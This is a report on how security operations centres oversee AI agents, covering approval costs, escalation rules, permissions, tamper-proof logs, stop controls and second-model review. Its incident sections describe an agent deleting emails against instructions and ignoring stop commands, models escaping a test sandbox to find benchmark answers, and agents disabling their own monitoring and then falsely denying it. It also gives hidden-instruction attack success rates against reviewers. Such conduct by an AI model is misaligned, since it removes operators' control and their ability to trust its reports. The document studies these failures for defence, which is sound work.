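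The tired reviewer catches one mistake in 20, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, asking about the payment server saves $2,500 and costs $2,495, so it is barely worthwhile. The table probably overstates the effect of tiredness, though, because a reviewer who approves almost everything also blocks fewer right actions. If *s* also fell to 0.01, the break-even point would be about $175,000.

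SANS, which sells security training, estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people. Damage may not speed up by as much. In one incident SANS describes, an attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands but still took four days to get from its first reconnaissance to a full attack. Even if damage does occur 47 times as fast, the defending agent should still ask before shutting down the payment server, but only if the answer comes within about 18 minutes.

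With the original figures, the agent should ask before taking an action for which a mistake would cost $100,000. If the request would sit unread for eight hours, the agent should act without asking. A SOC could reasonably have different rules for the afternoon and the middle of the night, or pay someone to be on call.

An agent can also take a small step while it waits for an answer. It might ask about shutting down the payment server and meanwhile block the server's connection to one suspicious address, which staff can reverse in seconds. If the block cut the damage from $2,350 a minute to $50, the cost of asking would fall from $33,545 to $2,495. This is often better than taking the full action immediately or only waiting, although the agent could block the wrong address and leave the intruder with another way in.

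### Deciding in advance when the agent must stop

Before an attack begins, someone has to set the conditions under which the agent escalates a decision to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the critics of approval prompts that people should set limits beforehand, and argues that those limits should include escalation conditions. It adds that reviewing only the overall pattern of an agent's actions comes too late to prevent harm that builds up over many small steps.

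Managers have long delegated to people in this way. But as Baum and colleagues point out, a manager can ask a subordinate whether they understand why something matters, and the subordinate usually knows a good deal about the organization. An agent may not, so the SOC must spell out reasons and priorities that a colleague would already know.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies recommends that agents stop and escalate when they are uncertain. This is sensible but not enough, because the models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed without expressing any doubt. A SOC also needs conditions that don't depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. It could require approval when an action affects a machine on a list of critical systems, when the agent has already locked 20 accounts in an hour, or when the agent tries a type of action for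 the first time. IMDA similarly recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work.

For the same reason, staff should apply the cost test to each type of action in advance. An overconfident agent that estimated *p* and *C* itself during an incident would conclude that it didn't need to ask.

Baum and colleagues divide this approach's possible failures into four kinds. In a SOC, staff might leave the payroll server off the list of critical systems (specification) or enter its name wrongly in the software (translation). The agent might find a way around the rule (compliance), or nobody might read the logs that would have revealed the problem (inspection). Each kind of failure has a different remedy, and improving the agent's behavior addresses only failures of compliance.

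### Who may approve, and for how long

An analyst is usually the best person to judge whether a threat is real, but the manager who runs a payment system knows more about what an hour without it would cost. They can agree on an estimate beforehand, so the analyst doesn't have to find the manager during an attack.

IMDA advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The same should apply to approvals. If a junior analyst isn't allowed to shut down the payment server, they shouldn't be able to approve an agent's request to do it, because they could then use the agent to get around the company's rules.

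Requiring two people to agree catches more mistakes, but it also takes longer and blocks more right actions. Suppose two reviewers make independent errors at the rates in the original example, either can refuse, and getting both answers takes 25 minutes. Together they stop 96% of wrong actions and block 19% of right ones. The review costs $40, which brings the total cost of asking to $4,585:

| Cost of a mistake | Net gain from one reviewer | Net gain from two reviewers |
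|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,505 | $215 |
| $500,000 | $37,505 | $43,415 |

The extra reviewer is worth having for the payment server but not for the lower-stakes action. Even for the server, the gain could disappear if both reviewers read the same misleading summary, because their errors would no longer be independent.

The six agencies suggest that several agents should have to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should also have to approve an action with high stakes. This saves reviewers' time, but it probably works best if the agents use different models and different evidence.

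An approval also needs an end date. In IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches a web page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. Similarly, an analyst in a SOC might let an agent isolate one laptop. Unless the rules limit that approval to the one laptop, the agent might treat it as permission to isolate the next ten.

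IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit an agent's plan instead of only approving or rejecting it. An analyst who can change "shut down the server" to "lock this account" can stop the attack with much less disruption. IMDA also suggests requiring reviewers to write a reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. Writing a reason takes time, so this requirement suits server shutdowns better than account locks.

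### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends that software deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. This is clearly right for many agents. If an agent can't get approval for a large purchase, the company can usually buy the item the next day. In security, denying an action may let an attack continue, so it isn't always the cautious choice.

Once a deadline has passed without an answer, the agent can only act or hold back. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pL*. With the original figures, acting is better if a mistake would cost less than 0.9 × 20,000 ÷ 0.1 = $180,000. Combined with the earlier break-even point, this gives three rules:

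| Cost of a mistake | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Under $31,000 | Act at once |
| $31,000 to $180,000 | Ask, then act if nobody answers |
| Over $180,000 | Ask, and hold back if nobody answers |

The upper limit depends heavily on *L*. A loss of $20,000 assumes that someone will soon stop the attack another way. If nobody will look until morning and the loss would be $100,000, the upper limit rises to $900,000, and the agent should shut down even the payment server without a person's answer.

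Attackers can exploit whichever default the agent follows when nobody answers its request for approval. If the agent waits, they can attack at three in the morning, and if it acts, they can trick the company into shutting down its own payments by faking an attack at that hour. A SOC can reduce both risks by passing an unanswered request to another person after a few minutes and having the agent take a smaller, reversible action in the meantime. For the most expensive actions, a SOC has no good substitute for a person who is available to answer.

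### Practising before an incident

Most organizations seem to have written approval rules but not practised for an agent going wrong. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a theCUBE Research study of 25 enterprise technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI or an agent.

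The sample is so small that, even if theCUBE had picked the leaders at random, up to about 18% of such organizations could be allowing high-risk actions without human involvement, and anywhere from 5% to 36% could have run a test. "Human involvement" could also mean anything from approving each action to watching a screen. But the gap between the two answers is large, and it is easy to explain, because a company can add an approval step by changing a setting, while running a test takes staff away from other work.

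Dave Vellante, theCUBE Research's chief analyst, compared this to companies that used to test switching to their backup systems but never switching back. Case has pointed out that restoring an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made to records and transactions. Staff may first have to work out what the agent did, and 11 of the 25 leaders acknowledged that they can't fully do so across their systems.

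A drill might begin with an agent wrongly locking 40 accounts on a Sunday night. Staff have to notice, stop the agent, find every account it touched and decide when to let it work again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* recommends deciding beforehand who may stop an AI system, exactly what that stops, how the business will keep running, and what evidence staff need before they restore the system's autonomy. According to several heads of security cited in the article, tests had uncovered AI services that couldn't stop immediately, so staff had to isolate them in several steps to be confident they had stopped.

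Drills can also replace some of the guesses in the cost test with measurements. If requests sent at night wait 90 minutes for an answer, not the assumed 15, the cost of asking rises from $2,495 to $5,870, and the break-even point from $31,000 to about $73,000. Planting some wrong requests and some right ones would show how often reviewers refuse each kind. Staff who know a drill is coming will probably answer faster than usual, so at least some drills should be unannounced.

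### What the EU's AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a human on the loop with the knowledge and power to intervene could be enough. Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules in advance may also be in line with Article 14, provided that people inspect the results and the agent escalates when it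 should.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending EU law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

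Most security agents probably won't count as high-risk even then. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. But recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. An agent that only triages alerts and locks accounts at a power company therefore seems to fall outside this category.

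The exclusion appears in a recital, which guides how courts read the law but doesn't create binding rules. Because of the word "solely", an agent that also controlled the power company's equipment couldn't rely on it. A security tool could also be high-risk under Annex III, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates the behaviour of workers. An agent that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data might well fall into that category, so a company that uses one needs legal advice about that particular use.

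### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's government launched its voluntary framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, because people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. Users can also require approval in other cases, such as purchases above a certain amount.

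IMDA also wants organizations to audit whether approval works, for example by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to review them. It warns that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The rate could also be low because the agent makes few mistakes, and a SOC would need to plant errors to tell the difference.

National cyber agencies are more cautious. In the joint guidance released on 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend requiring human approval for high-impact actions and classifying every action an agent can take by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want organizations to test how they would detect, contain and recover from an attacker taking over an agent.

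In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to set approval points for higher-risk activities and told organizations to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. In the same notice, the agency called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders.

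In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals stricter advice, recommending that they keep a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. That is realistic for one person using one assistant, but not for every action in a SOC.

The agencies' three criteria correspond fairly well to the harm and probability of a mistake in the test above, but they leave out the damage an attack does while an action waits for approval. A SOC that follows the advice and reserves every high-impact action for a person therefore also needs someone with the authority to approve those actions to be available at all hours.

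## Technology: limits, records and reversal

An approval rule only works if the agent can't act without approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

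Yue explained what happened in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation so the model can keep going. Her instruction was lost in the process. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about two minutes. The agent kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

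Yue's instruction was only text in the conversation, so it had no effect once compaction removed it. A setting on the email account that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have been a real limit, because delete commands would have failed even after the instruction was gone. Her test didn't expose the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A security agent that reads thousands of log entries in one investigation could similarly lose an instruction to ask before disabling accounts.

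### Checks before the account changes

Suppose an agent concludes that an intruder has used password spraying to get into a payroll clerk's account, and asks to disable the account. Ordinary software can run several checks before the account changes.

A security team can start checking an agent by looking it up in an inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. Microsoft sells an inventory that lists each agent's permissions, its sign-ins, an owner who handles the technical side, and a sponsor who is accountable for the agent's purpose. If the sponsor leaves the company, the role passes to the sponsor's manager. An analyst who doubts an agent's request can therefore find out whom to call. The inventory can have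 gaps, though, because agents built with earlier versions of some Microsoft tools may appear only as ordinary applications.

The agent should also sign in under its own identity, with its own keys. If it borrows an analyst's account, the logs will show that the analyst disabled the clerk's account. Even when the agent has its own identity, the log can fail to record it. Microsoft's identity security product, for example, by default uses a built-in system account on the domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts, to disable accounts. If a log entry names only that system account, an investigator would have to match it with another record to find out which agent or analyst made the request.

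An agent may need to read logs all night but disable a particular account only once. A short-lived credential can cover that one action and then expire, so an attacker who hijacks the agent an hour later has less access. The system should also check permissions at the moment of use. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at startup. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling add-on exploits those permissions to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

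It is hard to give an agent only the permissions it needs if nobody can predict what it will do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list how to do this as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The question is probably easier to answer for containment than for investigation, because a SOC can write down the few containment actions it wants an agent to take, while an investigation can lead almost anywhere.

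The request then goes to a policy check that runs outside the model and that the agent can't edit. The check applies the SOC's rules, which can depend on whether the account is on a protected list or whether the agent has already disabled 20 accounts in the past hour. It then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. The agent's arguments for the action aren't an input to the check, so they can't change the result.

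An enforced rule can still be too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for commands. Many of these permissions allowed the agent to run any program written in a common language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. A SOC would make the same mistake if it limited an agent's use of the "disable account" action but let it run any script on the domain controller, since a script could also disable accounts.

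### Where isolation helps

Before making the request, the agent may have opened the attacker's emails and files. It can do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit those in a set folder and run local commands, but needs approval to use the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

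An agent can't disable the clerk's account in a sandbox, because the action has to change a live system. A SOC can instead divide the work between two agents. One reads the attacker's material and can only submit a short request in a fixed format. The other can disable accounts but never sees the material. A hidden instruction in an email might still trick the first agent into naming the wrong account, but it couldn't make that agent delete a mailbox or change its own permissions.

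Isolation takes work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face incident.

### Records the agent can't change

Anyone investigating why the clerk couldn't log in needs to be able to reconstruct the agent's decision. The record should include what the agent looked up, the exact command, the credential it used, the rule that allowed the action and the name of anyone who approved it. It should also include the agent's explanation, which investigators can compare with the rest of the record.

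ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that AI agents weakened monitoring they were subject to, and that one then falsely denied having done so. The systems an agent uses should therefore keep their own logs, which the agent has no permission to change. If an agent disables an account overnight and its own report is missing or wrong, the domain controller will still have a record of the change.

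The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which the important entries are hard to find. Standards for agents' logs are also unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask how to make the logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to the person who authorized it. According to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has since published a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments. In the meantime, a SOC could give each request a number and store that number with the approval, the credential and the resulting change. An investigator could then find every record of the clerk's case with one search.

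### Undoing the action

If the suspicious login turns out to be the clerk's own, from a hotel, an analyst using one of Microsoft's security products can open the history of automatic actions, select the one that restricted the clerk's access and choose "Undo". Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes re-enabling a disabled account from the same kind of record, once staff have dealt with the risk and finished investigating.

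People should be able to reverse an action without the agent's help. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the removal. A SOC should check that it can undo each type of action before letting an agent take it.

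The undo function also needs a record of the state before the agent acted. If an agent disables 40 accounts, three of which were already disabled because their owners had left the company, re-enabling all 40 would give an attacker three unused accounts to try.

Sometimes staff need to roll back the agent as well. If it began disabling the wrong accounts after an update, restoring the accounts won't help for long unless staff also return the agent to its earlier version.

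### Stopping the agent

Yue's stop messages went to the same model that had lost her first instruction. A reliable stop control has to work even when the model doesn't follow instructions, for example by shutting down the program or cutting off its access.

Microsoft lets an organization's staff disable one agent, every agent built from the same template, or all the organization's agents. An agent's owner or sponsor can disable it without waiting for an administrator, which helps outside working hours. A disabled agent cannot get new access tokens, the temporary credentials that let software into other systems.

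After staff disable an agent, the access tokens it already holds may still work. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. With a newer mechanism, services can reject a token early, but Microsoft warns this can take up to 15 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the version for software identities covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to its cloud data. An agent that staff disable at 2:15 might therefore keep access to other services until about 3:15. Staff who need to stop it immediately may also have to shut down the machine it runs on.

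The same delay can also weaken the containment. An intruder already in the clerk's account may have a valid token too, so the agent should ask to end open sessions as well as disable the account.

Stopping every agent at once has side effects. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that other products may fail, sometimes silently, and that teams may rebuild their agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognize. Stopping a single agent will usually do less damage, but staff need an inventory that shows which one to stop. A recovery drill is a good time to measure how long it takes to find and stop that agent.

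### Letting a second model review the request

Fixed rules can't settle every case. An analyst who writes "deal with the sprayed account" probably wants the agent to disable the account but not delete its mailbox. In automatic review, a second model makes this kind of judgment, so routine actions can go ahead without a person's approval.

Anthropic's version for Claude Code, called auto mode, allows edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, without review. The reviewing model checks the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same information before deciding.

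The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans these files and pages before they reach the agent and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic published these error rates:

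| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure and the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

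In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

In Anthropic's later test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so they would have added little as a second check. This was below their overall rate, perhaps because the commands that auto mode missed also looked less alarming to people.

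Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the test.

### OpenAI's version, and tests by outsiders

OpenAI's Auto-review checks actions that Codex tries to take outside its sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, it reviewed 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three.

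In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of those caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the cases differ. The designs also differ. OpenAI's reviewer receives the evidence returned by the agent's tools but not the agent's private reasoning. This lets it check whether the evidence supports an action, but also means that an attacker's text can reach it.

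Results depend heavily on the test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try hidden-instruction attacks on both companies' agents. According to Anthropic, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without review and 5.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had little to prevent. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

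Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did much worse in a test of 128 requests about running software systems, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But many of the risky actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without consulting the reviewer. A SOC would have the same gap if its reviewer checked every command to disable an account, but the agent could edit, without review, a list that another program uses to lock accounts.

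### What automatic review could do in a SOC

The SOC with 130 containment requests a day receives 910 a week, of which about nine are wrong. A reviewer with auto mode's error rates would miss one or two of the wrong requests and block about four correct ones. Only the requests it blocked, about 11 a week, would need further attention.

If the reviewer's refusals of those 11 requests are final, one or two wrong actions a week go ahead. If a person decides them instead and approves wrong requests as often as the AI-review group in Yan's experiment did, about five go ahead. If people review all 910 requests and do as badly as Anthropic's testers, nearly eight go ahead. A person who can overrule the reviewer therefore needs time to investigate, and 11 cases a week should leave enough.

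This calculation is optimistic because auto mode's error rates come from coding, where the main question is whether the user authorized an action. In containment, it is often whether the threat is real. A reviewer designed like Anthropic's could stop an agent that disables 50 accounts after an analyst asked for one, but it couldn't determine whether the clerk's login came from an intruder, because it is never given the login records. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

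### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

A second model that reviews an agent's requests helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong requests and the reviewer misses 10% of ordinary errors. If the two models share no misunderstandings, ten wrong requests get through. But if 40 of the requests come from a shared misunderstanding, such as treating every login through a certain privacy service as hostile, the reviewer approves all 40 and misses six of the other 60, so 46 get through.

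Vaughan (2026) raises this concern about Codex, whose reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent. He cites data on code reviews suggesting that an AI product comments less on its own work than a different product would. This evidence is indirect, because fewer comments could also mean fewer needless complaints. Vaughan still considers the reviewer useful for its speed and its detailed view of the agent's actions.

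Tests with artificial errors can miss misunderstandings that the reviewer shares with the agent, since the errors don't come from the agent's own misunderstandings. Anthropic's 52 real cases are better in this respect because Claude made the mistakes and another Claude model reviewed them. But the test can include a shared misunderstanding only if a person noticed the resulting action.

Hiding the agent's explanation keeps it from swaying the reviewer, but a reviewer built on a similar model may still reach the same wrong conclusion. A SOC can use a reviewer from another developer, although models trained on similar material may still share some errors. It can also give the reviewer different evidence, or use fixed rules for the most damaging actions. For example, auto mode's reviewer should by default never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks.

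Better information seems to have helped auto mode's reviewer catch more attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts about the systems it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also fell on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the company hadn't simply tuned the reviewer to known cases.

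### What an approver should see

If the request to disable the clerk's account does reach a person, the prompt should contain more than the agent's summary. Separate software can collect the same facts for every request of this type, so the agent can't leave out the ones that count against its conclusion:

| What the approver needs to know | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|
| Whose account it is and what depends on it | The staff directory and the list of critical systems |
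| Why the login looks hostile | The original login records, including the clerk's usual pattern |
| What exactly will change | The command that the policy check received |
| What the agent did and didn't look at | The log of its searches |
| What staff can undo | The SOC's tested procedure |

The agent might report "a login from a new country after 40 failed attempts". The original records might also show that the clerk whose account it was confirmed the login on her usual phone, and that the failed attempts came from a different address. The agent's statement would be accurate, but these details would give the approver good reason to refuse the agent's request.

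Software can also check an agent's reports against system logs, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. They also recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. If the agent reports that it examined the clerk's laptop but the log has no record of it, the prompt should show that discrepancy at the top. It should also mark any evidence an outsider could have written, such as the text of an email.

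No experiment described so far has tested whether prompts like this help analysts catch more mistakes. The checklist that made people more confident about the errors they missed came from the agent's own account, so that result doesn't count against independent evidence. But independent evidence can still be wrong. If the login records place an internet address in the wrong country, they will mislead both the agent and the approver. So the approver should be able to run another search, or call the clerk on the number in the staff directory, not one from an email the agent found.
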